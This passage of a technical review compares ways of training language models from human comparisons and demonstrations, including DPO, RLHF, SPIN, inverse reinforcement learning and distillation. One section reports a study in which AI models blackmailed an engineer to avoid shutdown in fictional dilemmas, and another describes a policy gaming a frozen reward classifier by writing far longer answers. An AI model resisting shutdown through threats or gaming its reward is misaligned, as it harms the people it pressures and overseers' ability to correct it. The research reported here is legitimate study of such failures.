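Swamy and colleagues then tried to reproduce the theorem's conditions in practice. They used Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit data and openly available pretrained models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Starting from an SFT model, they ran DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons, which is called offline training because the data are fixed. They also trained a reward model from the same SFT model and comparisons, adding only a layer that outputs a score.

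Online training uses fresh answers from the model, so the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranked them. The team then ran DPO with the top summary as the chosen answer and the bottom summary as the rejected one. The algorithm, its settings and the number of training steps were the same as before.

When GPT-4o judged the results, the online model's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline model's. The gap stayed about the same when the team trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons. A round of online training also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, more than a second pass through the human comparisons did. To check that the online models were not just exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, the researchers calculated how well each model met the training objective. The extra online round improved that too.

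The fresh answers did not have to come from the latest version of the policy. The team generated all the summaries in one batch before online training began and did not update them as the policy changed. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that DPO does much better than its standard form when it is repeated in rounds, with new pairs from the updated model each time. In one of the studies it reviews, training in rounds could even beat continuous sampling.

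### Do fresh answers help in themselves?

One explanation is that a policy learns more from answers it is likely to write. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) reached this view in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* after ruling out several others. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model to stand in for human judges and used it to relabel four public sets of comparisons. They then trained 770-million-parameter policies with IPO, a close relative of DPO, either on the fixed data (offline) or on fresh answers (online). At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally gave better results, and its best results beat the best offline results on all four datasets.

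Tang and colleagues tested whether online training did better because it covered more kinds of answer. They saved every answer from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline, using the same labels. On most of the datasets, the new policy did little better than one trained on the original fixed data. The main exception was a set of chatbot conversations, where it came close to the online policy. Shuffling did harm only when it was heavy, so it seems to matter that each batch comes from a policy close to the current one.

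Using better answers in offline training did not solve the problem either. When the finished online policy generated both answers in every pair, offline training produced a model only slightly better than the SFT model and much worse than the online policy. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, which is the starting point for training.

Larger models reduce the problem. The gap shrank slowly as Tang and colleagues increased the policy to 11 billion parameters. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models trained to judge computer code, found that reinforcement learning on fresh outputs beat offline DPO by 23.27 points with 1.5 billion parameters but by only 6.65 with 14 billion. The scores measure how well each judge picked the best of several programs. Part of the gap at the smaller size arose because offline training broke down, and the model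 produced unreadable verdicts and did worse than chance.

Swamy and colleagues object that this explanation has no mechanism. All the information about people's preferences in the reward model that labels the fresh answers comes from the old comparisons. In principle, one could also calculate the best policy for a given reward model without sampling from the policy. But nobody can do that calculation over every possible answer, so sampling may still be necessary in practice.

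One of Swamy and colleagues' own experiments also fits Tang and colleagues' view. To build a new set of comparisons, Swamy and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the better summary in pairs written by the SFT model. Online training from the SFT model then did only about as well as offline DPO. More samples from the SFT model added little when the fixed data already came from it.

### Staying close to the starting model

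*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes the gap between RLHF and DPO to the way DPO limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy. RLHF measures the KL penalty on answers the policy generates, whereas DPO's loss can miss changes in answers outside the dataset.

The proof uses three possible answers. Suppose the reference policy writes A half the time, B half the time and C never, and that people like A and B equally. The implicit rewards of A and B should then both be zero. If DPO with β = 0.1 makes both rewards 0.01 too low, the probabilities of A and B each fall from 0.5 to about 0.45. The remaining 10 per cent or so goes to C, however bad C is. The loss stays the same because the gap between A and B has not changed, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is now infinite.

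RLHF can't go this far wrong if the reward model's scores stay between −M and M. The reference policy pays no penalty, so the best policy must have a higher or equal score after its own penalty. Its average reward can be at most 2M above the reference policy's, which means that

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2M/β

DPO is therefore guaranteed to find a good policy only if the reference policy gives reasonable probability to every answer that any policy might produce. RLHF needs this only for answers from policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. A real language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the two requirements differ in degree.

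Song and colleagues tested the idea by adding to DPO a KL penalty measured on the policy's own unlabelled answers. They tried this method, HyPO, on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

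The penalty helped, but the win rates were still below those in earlier work with PPO. Three of the researchers on this study, including Swamy, also worked on the 2025 paper, which treats weak regularisation as only part of the explanation. It adds that some methods with no reference policy do well, and that its Reddit experiments used the same form of regularisation online and offline. The second point is weaker than it looks because, on Song and colleagues' account, the same formula should work better on samples from the reference policy than on a fixed set of answers from elsewhere.

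### Easier optimisation or broader data

Another possibility is that offline training is more likely to get stuck on a poor solution. Swamy and colleagues used the same algorithm for both kinds of training, so any difference must come from the data. Redundant data can sometimes make a problem easier to solve, just as filling in extra squares of a Sudoku puzzle helps even if the original clues already determined the answer. To test this, they generated and labelled summaries for more posts, nearly tripling the data for online training. The win rate hardly changed, which makes this explanation less likely, although the first batch of fresh answers might already have provided all the help that redundancy can.

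Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies do. The best public reward models learn from a wide mix of comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues' data include summaries from many different policies. The experiment with comparisons between summaries from a single SFT model also tested this idea. Even with such narrow data, a round of online training improved the model already trained with offline DPO.

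### Answers unlike the training data

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) argues that sampling fresh answers during training helps more when the reference policy rarely writes good ones, because the policy then has to change a lot. If the reference policy already writes good answers often, offline training can be enough.

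To control where the good answers lay relative to the reference policy's usual ones, Tajwar and colleagues based the reward on answer length. In one task, shorter was always better, although the reference policy seldom wrote very short answers. In another, the ideal was the average length in the dataset, 203 tokens. A third also rewarded short answers, but 95 per cent of the answers in the comparisons were cut short, so the comparison data no longer resembled the reference policy's answers.

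| Best answers | Answers in the comparisons | Did fresher samples help? | Did DPO beat SFT on the chosen answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | Like the reference policy's | Yes | Yes |
| Very short | Mostly cut short | Yes, with larger gaps during training | Yes |
| Average length | Like the reference policy's | Hardly | No, they were about equal |

In the tasks that rewarded short answers, DPO on fresh samples did best, so sampling and lowering the probability of bad answers each helped. Tajwar and colleagues relate both to the two directions of KL divergence. SFT on chosen answers trains the model to cover every good answer, as minimising KL(P‖Q) does. Sampling from the policy and lowering the probability of bad answers both make the policy concentrate more quickly on a few good ones.

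DPO also beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers in tests with ordinary instructions and a reward model trained on human preferences. But the table suggests that SFT, the simpler method, can be good enough when the model already often writes good answers.

Swamy and colleagues think this account assumes that reward models generalise better than policies to unfamiliar answers. They tested the assumption with three kinds of judge, trained on the same comparisons from the same starting model. A standard reward model was the most accurate on unseen comparisons, followed by a policy trained to judge by its log-probabilities without a reference policy, and then by DPO's implicit reward. The three ranked in the same order at picking the best of n summaries as the number of samples grew.

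Reward models generalise better, at least here. But all three judges started with the same knowledge, and the standard reward model did better even on comparisons like those it had trained on. Better generalisation to unfamiliar answers therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### Simple judges and complicated writers

Swamy and colleagues hypothesize that a model that judges text well is often simpler than one that writes it well. A model judging a summary might check whether it includes the main point, adds nothing false and reads well, while a model writing one has to choose every word so that the whole summary passes those checks. Similarly, checking a completed Sudoku grid is easier than solving the puzzle. This difference in difficulty is called the generation-verification gap.

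An invented example shows how this could reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose there are 20 posts with four possible summaries each. There are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, policies that pick one summary per post. Identifying one of them takes about 40 bits, and therefore at least 40 comparisons. If people's preferences follow one of only 1,000 simple rules, and each rule has one best summary per post, finding the right rule takes about 10 bits. Once a learner has the rule, it can compute the best summaries without further human labels.

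Learning a judge first reduces how much information the learner needs, because the learner then considers only policies that are best for some simple judge. It does not add information to the comparisons. The hypothesis therefore resolves the puzzle without violating the data processing inequality, which limits how much information the comparisons provide but not how much a learner needs.

A second theorem shows that direct training on comparisons would give the same result as RLHF with a simple reward model if it were restricted to policies that are optimal for simple reward models. This assumes that the policies and reward models can represent the solutions. The only known practical way to restrict training like this is to train a reward model and then optimise the policy against it.

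DPO doesn't avoid the problem, even though its policy is also an implicit reward model, because the probability a policy gives each token has to take into account the rest of the answer. Whether to begin a summary with "My" or "After", for example, depends on how good all the summaries that could follow are. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze, where a judge can learn from a few examples to prefer routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction.

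The hypothesis needs one more assumption, because the reward models in these experiments were about as large as the policies and could have represented equally complicated functions. Swamy and colleagues assume that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the networks are large enough to represent both. Much research supports this tendency, although there is no agreed explanation for it.

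Some direct evidence suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of n summaries almost as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and much larger ones did no better.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) support part of this theoretically in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They construct a case where the true reward depends on only a few features, and show that RLHF needs far fewer samples than DPO to learn an effective reward model. But a simple judge is not the only possible source of an advantage, because they also show that online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO when the policies and reward models can represent the same functions and neither can represent the true reward.

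### Two tasks where the advantage disappeared

If the hypothesis is right, online training should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

The researchers first made the summaries easier to write by limiting them to two words. GPT-4o wrote the pairs of summaries used for training and chose the winner of each pair. A round of online training after offline DPO now raised the win rate by at most about 1 point. They tested on 6,000 posts instead of the usual 600, so they were less likely to miss a large effect.

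The next experiment made judging harder by rewarding word overlap with a summary written by a person. ROUGE-L measures this overlap by counting how many of that summary's words appear in the model's summary in the same order. To judge this well, a reward model would in effect have to store the human summary of every post, and a model that had stored them could also write them out. Online training brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the model still had room to improve.

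These are the best tests of the hypothesis so far, because they could have contradicted it. But other explanations could account for the results. A model choosing two words at a low temperature may write nearly the same summary 25 times, leaving few differences for the reward model to score. In the word-overlap test, the reward model couldn't see the human summary and may have been inaccurate. Training against an inaccurate reward model would be unlikely to help, whichever explanation is right.

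The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will close once there are enough comparisons to determine the best policy directly. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of this in the range they tested. They suggest closing the gap would take far more data than they had, so this prediction remains untested.

### Judging without being able to write

Part of the argument for the hypothesis is that DPO's implicit reward is a worse judge because the same network also has to learn to write. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that it does not have to. Suppose an implicit reward model gives every correct answer a score at least δ higher than every incorrect one. It can do this even if the policy's total probability of writing a correct answer is no more than

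e^(δ/β) × the reference policy's probability of a correct answer

If δ is 1, β is 0.1 and the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, this limit is about one in 45,000. The model would judge perfectly and still almost never write a correct answer, because the implicit reward depends only on how much an answer's probability has changed from its probability under the reference policy.

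The team tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method can find one efficiently in every network. The team trained Pythia 1B on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. DPO's implicit reward ranked 99.3 per cent of new pairs correctly, and a standard reward model 98.0 per cent, but the DPO-trained model never produced a correct route.

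Razin and colleagues think implicit rewards are usually less accurate than standard reward models because they depend too much on the exact tokens in an answer. Raising the score of one answer may not raise the score of a paraphrase, and can lower it. In experiments with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, standard reward models were more accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, implicit rewards did as well or better.

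This is a serious objection to Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why the three kinds of judge differed in accuracy. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a judge narrows the search for a good policy. In fact, the Hamiltonian cycle experiment shows that a model can fit its comparisons almost perfectly and still be unable to write a good answer. Tang and colleagues also found little relation between how accurately a policy ranked answers and how well it wrote them. Their offline policies ranked the original pairs correctly 60 to 70 per cent of the time. The online policies did no better than chance on the same pairs, but wrote better answers.

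### Models that judge their own writing

If judging really is easier than writing, a model should be able to improve by learning from its own judgements. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested this on short stories. They define the gap in a way that researchers can measure. Let G be the average quality of a single answer from a model, and let V(N) be the average quality of the answer that the same model picks from N attempts. The model has a generation-verification gap if, for some N,

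V(N) − G > 0

The model compared every pair of stories and picked the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then judged the quality of its picks. Even with only two stories to choose from, the pick was better on average than a single attempt. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for Qwen3-8B than for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

The team then used these judgements for training. A frozen copy of Qwen3-4B compared the policy's stories two at a time, and each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The judge started with one criterion, and the team added another every 100 steps, giving the newest criterion half of the weight. Human judges preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time. On one test of fiction, GPT-5.2 preferred it to the original 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for a model trained on absolute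 scores from a fixed list of criteria. The two trained models differed in both the kind of score and the schedule of criteria, so the comparison doesn't show how much the pairwise judgements contributed.

No person compared any stories during training, and no stronger model supplied the judgements. Apart from the criteria, the improvement had to come from the model's existing ability to judge stories. This fits Swamy and colleagues' account of how optimising against a judge can help without new information about what people want.

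A model is not always a good enough judge of its own work. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used language models as judges to train a policy with 1.7 billion parameters, and found that improvement depended on the judge being more capable than the policy. Training the judge on the policy's own answers also mattered. Judges trained on other models' answers became more accurate on their own tests but did not produce a better policy. A simple judge may be enough for Reddit summaries, but some tasks seem to need one that is more capable than the policy and trained on its answers.

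### What carries over to demonstrations

Offline DPO and the reward models in these experiments both learn from human comparisons, which a developer with only demonstrations doesn't have. The experiments therefore don't show how much that developer would gain by collecting comparisons instead. But SFT, like offline DPO, fits the policy directly to a fixed set of human data, so if the generation-verification gap makes direct fitting inefficient, SFT should have the same problem. Swamy and colleagues note that their analysis also applies to demonstrations.

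A theorem described in *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a study of systems that propose several actions and use a learned verifier to pick one, deals with demonstrations more directly. It concerns n examples from experts who solve problems in different ways. For a policy that imitates them, the shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than in proportion to

σ/√n

where σ measures how much the experts' solutions vary. For a verifier trained on the rewards in the same dataset, the expected error shrinks roughly in proportion to

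H/n

where H is the number of steps in a solution. With 100 times as many examples, the first quantity falls to a tenth of its value and the second to a hundredth. The verifier's advantage may not appear until the dataset is large, since long solutions make H large.

The theorem also assumes that the verifier's dataset includes a reward for each expert's solution. An SFT dataset normally contains the labeller's answer but no grade, so a developer who wants to train a judge on it has to get information about worse answers from somewhere else.

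## Narrowing the gap without human comparisons

If the demonstrations are better than what the model writes, a developer can treat each one as preferred to the model's own answer, without paying anyone to compare them. If this recovers much of the improvement from RLHF, then SFT works less well partly because of how it uses demonstrations. Developers can also take demonstrations from stronger models, or use a program to check the answers.

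### Inferring a reward from examples

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from demonstrations. As in RLHF, the best policy for a reward r under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β). The method adjusts r until this policy gives the demonstrations as high a likelihood as possible. Each update moves the reward model's parameters in the direction

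(1/β) [∇r(demonstration) − ∇r(model's own answer)]

Updating the reward model raises the demonstration's score and lowers the score of the policy's own output. Training alternates between these updates and updates to the policy.

If the reward could take any form, so could the policy, and the best fit would be the same as for SFT. Restricting the reward changes the result. Li, Zeng and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, a reference policy that gives each a probability of one third, and a single demonstration. SFT pushes the probability of the demonstrated answer towards 1. If the reward has to stay between 0 and R, inverse reinforcement learning stops at

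e^(R/β) / (2 + e^(R/β))

When R is 1 and β is 0.5, the demonstrated answer has a probability of about 79 per cent, and the other answers keep about 11 per cent each. Leaving them some probability is an advantage if they are also good answers.

The team also trained models on only the preferred answers from a public set of comparisons, using either SFT or inverse reinforcement learning. On new pairs, the SFT models gave the rejected answers a higher probability than the preferred ones, while the inverse reinforcement learning models did the reverse.

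*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the reward much further. Its method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers describing its length, its mix of topics, and how helpful and harmless another model rates it. A simple classifier learns to use these numbers to tell demonstrations from the policy's answers, and the policy earns a higher reward the more its answers resemble demonstrations. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, and a Gemini model judged the trained models against the original Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.

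| Training | Win rate with 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate with 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

PARED raised the win rate by nearly 7 points after SFT on the same 4,000 demonstrations, so SFT had not used everything in them. Some of the gain may also have come from the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, which another model supplied. With Qwen, maximising those ratings directly after SFT lowered the win rate to 73.8 per cent, which suggests that the demonstrations mattered too. With a Gemma model, however, maximising the ratings gave a win rate of 75.9 per cent, compared with 61.8 per cent for PARED.

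A policy can also exploit a reward learned from demonstrations. The classifier associated longer answers with demonstrations, and when the team stopped updating it, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The final win rate was 58.1 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent when the team kept updating the classifier on the policy's latest answers.

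Other work connects inverse reinforcement learning more closely to SFT. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) treats inverse reinforcement learning as an extension of maximum likelihood that takes more work but can give better and more varied answers. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that SFT is a special case of one form of inverse reinforcement learning, so an SFT model already contains an implicit reward for each token. Extracting this reward and using it for reinforcement learning improved on the SFT models in tests of instruction-following.

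### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), like DPO, needs no separate reward model. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) have the model answer the prompts in an SFT dataset. They then train it with a loss of the same form as DPO's, using the dataset's answer as chosen and the model's as rejected. The improved model generates the rejected answers for the next round.

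Chen, Deng and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned with SFT on about 200,000 conversations, and used 50,000 prompts from those conversations for SPIN. The model's average score on six tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and its MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. Two more epochs of SFT improved the average by no more than 1 per cent. After two rounds, the SPIN model also outscored one trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged. The researchers say SPIN makes fuller use of human data, but OpenAI's models had generated the conversations used here.

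Li, Zeng and colleagues show that SPIN is a special case of one of their own methods. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model as the original study, they found that two rounds of SPIN raised the average score from 59.48 to 61.02, a smaller gain than the roughly 4 points first reported. Sampling new answers more often raised the average only to 61.03. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model, no version gained as much as half a point.

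Swamy and colleagues prove that a linear version of SPIN has the same expected gradient as SFT. In this version the loss falls in direct proportion to the gap between the two log-probability ratios, and each step moves the policy in the direction

∇ log π(demonstration) − ∇ log π(model's own answer)

The second term averages to zero over answers sampled from the current policy, as it did for DPO with random rejected answers, so only the SFT update is left. The theorem holds regardless of which policies the model can represent.

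The algorithm that Chen, Deng and colleagues ran differs from this in two ways. Its logistic loss gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well, and its rejected answers come from the model as it was at the start of the round, not as it is being updated. They avoided a linear loss because it has no minimum, so training could keep lowering the probability of the old answers indefinitely. SPIN's gains over SFT therefore probably depend on these details.

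SPIN also has the same target as SFT. Under ideal conditions, each round produces a policy proportional to

π_old(y) × [P(y) / π_old(y)]^(1/λ)

where P is the distribution of the demonstrations and λ plays the role of β in DPO. Suppose 70 per cent of demonstrators are careful and the model is careful half of the time. With λ at 2, the model is careful 60 per cent of the time after one round and 65 per cent after two, and it gradually approaches 70. It then stops improving, because its answers are indistinguishable from the demonstrators'. Human comparisons could push it past 70 per cent, as in the earlier example. Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations puts a ceiling on their method.

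### Learning from a stronger model

Demonstrations from a stronger model raise that ceiling, but a model trained on them may not reach it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned smaller open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers often rated the new models' answers as highly as ChatGPT's, but the models had copied ChatGPT's style more than its accuracy. They improved little or not at all on tasks that the training answers did not cover well.

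Whether a model learns more than style from demonstrations depends partly on how capable it already is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several pretrained models on the same 20,480 mathematics solutions, all written by Qwen3-32B with its reasoning included. The stronger models learned methods, such as going back to correct a mistake, that also helped in other subjects, while the weaker ones mostly learned to write at length.

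Distillation trains a weaker model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) explains that SFT on text the teacher has written is the off-policy form. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer, and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Robotics researchers use a similar remedy for compounding errors.

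The teacher's probabilities also help with SFT's equal treatment of every token. In the earlier prescription example, a model that gave "large" or "twice" a probability of 0.1 got the same upward push, 0.9, for either word. Suppose a teacher gives "large" a probability of 0.5, because "big" would do as well, but gives "twice" 0.99. If training minimises KL(teacher‖student), the push is the teacher's probability minus the student's, which is 0.4 for "large" and 0.89 for "twice".

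This benefit doesn't require the student to write the text, since a teacher can assign probabilities to any text. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separately varied which model wrote the text and the direction of the KL divergence. They distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into ones with 1 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. The best average accuracy was 72 per cent when the student wrote the text and 73 per cent when the teacher did. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more: accuracy was between 71 and 73 per cent in every setting with KL(teacher‖student), but ranged from 35 to 72 per cent with KL(student‖teacher).

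Piskorz and colleagues also question a common argument for on-policy training, that it preserves what a model already knows. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT at similar performance on a new task, and attributed this to the model staying closer to the original in KL divergence. Piskorz and colleagues instead found that forgetting depended mainly on the size of the training steps. Scores on other tests changed by at most 1.3 points with small steps and fell by 11 to 14 points with large ones, whichever model wrote the text. On-policy text did help student models on harder versions of the arithmetic task, but this advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

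These results suggest that sampling from the student matters less than many researchers have assumed. But every student in the main experiments learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities. A human demonstration provides only one token at each position, so the results don't show that SFT on human answers would work equally well.

A better teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the training signal weakens when the two models reason very differently, even if the teacher scores higher. *Dr. OPD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) weights each of the teacher's signals to improve the student's expected reward as much as possible. This raised average mathematics scores by 9.7 points over ordinary on-policy distillation, and the student surpassed its teacher.

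The teacher can be a copy of the student with more information. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that put a demonstration in the copy's prompt and have the copy score the student's attempt. The student's prompt contains only the original question. A developer can therefore use a human demonstration to judge the model's own text without training the model to reproduce the labeller's words.

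### Does SFT memorise?

A program can check some answers without a teacher or a human judge, by running code against tests or comparing the solution to a mathematics problem with the known result. Reinforcement learning with such checkers often uses the GRPO algorithm, which samples a group of answers to each prompt. To calculate each answer's weight in training, it subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If correct answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and two out of eight are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight get the same score, their weights are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

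*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared this kind of training with SFT. In one task, the model combined four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model followed directions through a city, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. These are the results for the text versions of both tasks under the new rules.

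| Task | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards (problems solved) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

SFT made the models much worse under new rules, while reinforcement learning made them better. Chu and colleagues still needed some SFT first to give the model's output a stable format that the checker could parse.

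Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blamed unchanging training prompts for SFT's failure to generalize. When they gave SFT models new rules but scored the answers by the old ones, the models did about as well as in training. The models had learned to ignore the instructions and were still solving the problems by the old rules. Varying the rules during training largely fixed this. Adding worked reasoning to the examples helped with harder problems, and SFT with both changes matched or beat reinforcement learning.

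Training time matters as well. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on good solutions to mathematics problems and tested it on other subjects. After one epoch it had gained little on some tests and got worse on others, as earlier studies had found. After eight epochs, its score had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent on programming problems and from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent on graduate-level science questions. Training on poor solutions lowered the programming score to 20.4 per cent. Even the good solutions made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

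Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning usually gets more data than SFT. In their experiments, it used eight answers per prompt, while SFT used one. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on one answer per prompt did less well. SFT did about as well as reinforcement learning when it used the same number of answers, about 138,000. Although 98,000 of those answers were wrong, including them helped. The team suggests that they still contained useful steps.

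SFT did better still when 90% of the answers came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning and the rest from a larger model. Lin, Sang and colleagues also got their worked reasoning from a model tuned with reinforcement learning. These studies show that the SFT objective doesn't prevent generalisation, but they don't show that a developer could have skipped reinforcement learning, because SFT was teaching the model good answers that had been found through reinforcement learning.

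### What checkers add to demonstrations

Reinforcement learning may add little when good demonstrations are available. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this on diagnosing faults in computer systems that train AI models. One program generated the problems and perfect answers, and a second program gave partial credit for each correct part of an answer. Sagtani and Garg fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,200 of the perfect answers and then ran 60 steps of GRPO.

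| Training | Score on hard problems | Score on problems of a changed form |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| SFT | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |

SFT added about 52 points on a 100-point scale. In the main analysis, which left out some types of problem, GRPO then added 0.22 points on the hard set (95 per cent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51), a gain that could not be distinguished from zero. On the changed problems, it added 0.33 points (0.02 to 0.68).

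Sagtani and Garg suggest that the SFT model's remaining mistakes were too consistent for GRPO to correct. The model's three attempts got identical scores on 95 of the 160 hard problems that it had not fully solved, and GRPO cannot learn from a group of attempts with identical scores. The experiment used one small model, one short run of reinforcement learning and flawless demonstrations, so the results could be quite different in other settings.

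Human demonstrations are rarely flawless and may teach some qualities better than others. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained models on 22,000 programs with bugs and the fixes people had written. Models trained with SFT learned to make small changes, as the people had, but struggled to fix more bugs. Reinforcement learning with a checker fixed more of them, but often by rewriting the whole program. They then multiplied the checker's reward by a second model's estimated probability that a person had written the fix. This raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent and kept the changes small. Using only the second model's estimate as the reward did not improve accuracy.

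This experiment suggests a limit to inverse reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on demonstrations can easily learn that people make small changes, but learning what makes a change correct is much harder. SFT was at some disadvantage, though, because the human fixes came without any reasoning, while models trained with the other methods could develop their own.

### Examples that explain the reasons

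The content of the examples can also affect how well SFT generalises. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on good responses to such dilemmas cut the rate of blackmail from 22 to 15 per cent, according to Clauday's summary of the study, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*. When the same responses included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3 per cent.

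In another dataset, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma, and the example answer gave thoughtful advice. Supervised learning on three million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens that closely resembled the test, and did better on a separate assessment of the model's behaviour. So example answers can change how a model acts in situations quite unlike the examples, without anyone comparing answers. But the study compared kinds of training data, so it doesn't show whether learning from human comparisons would have worked better.

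### Current training recipes

The 2025 reports on DeepSeek-R1 (from the Chinese company DeepSeek), Qwen3 (from Alibaba) and Olmo 3 (from the Allen Institute for AI) show how developers combine these methods.

| Model | SFT | Comparisons | Automatic checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Starts the model on a few thousand worked solutions; a later round uses about 800,000 examples, mostly correct solutions from an earlier version | Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, in the last stage | Mathematics, code and logic |
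| Qwen3 | Introduces long reasoning, then combines it with quick answers | A reward model trained on human preferences, for open-ended requests | Mathematics and code, then formats and instructions |
| Olmo 3 | Teaches reasoning from other models' worked solutions | DPO on pairs that rank a large Qwen model's answer above a tiny one's | Mathematics, code and precise instructions |

All three start with SFT, but how much of it to do depends on what follows. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that SFT needs long training when used alone, but that too much of it may do harm if reinforcement learning comes next.

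The reports also show why smaller models often skip most of this sequence. DeepSeek's team ran reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then solved 47.0 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems. After SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers instead, the same pretrained model solved 72.6 per cent. Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model solved 74.4 per cent of those problems after on-policy distillation and 67.6 per cent after reinforcement learning, and distillation needed about a tenth of the computing time.

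Comparisons now have a narrower role in these recipes than in InstructGPT. Automatic checks have replaced them where a program can recognise a correct answer, and Olmo 3 uses pairs in which the stronger model's response is labelled as the better one, without a person choosing. For requests with no correct answer to check against, such as creative writing and general advice, DeepSeek and Alibaba still use reward models trained on preferences.

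## Where comparative judgements mislead

When a request has no known correct answer, a program can't catch a judge's mistakes. If people consistently prefer wrong answers, the reward model learns their mistake, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to exploit it.

### What raters overlook

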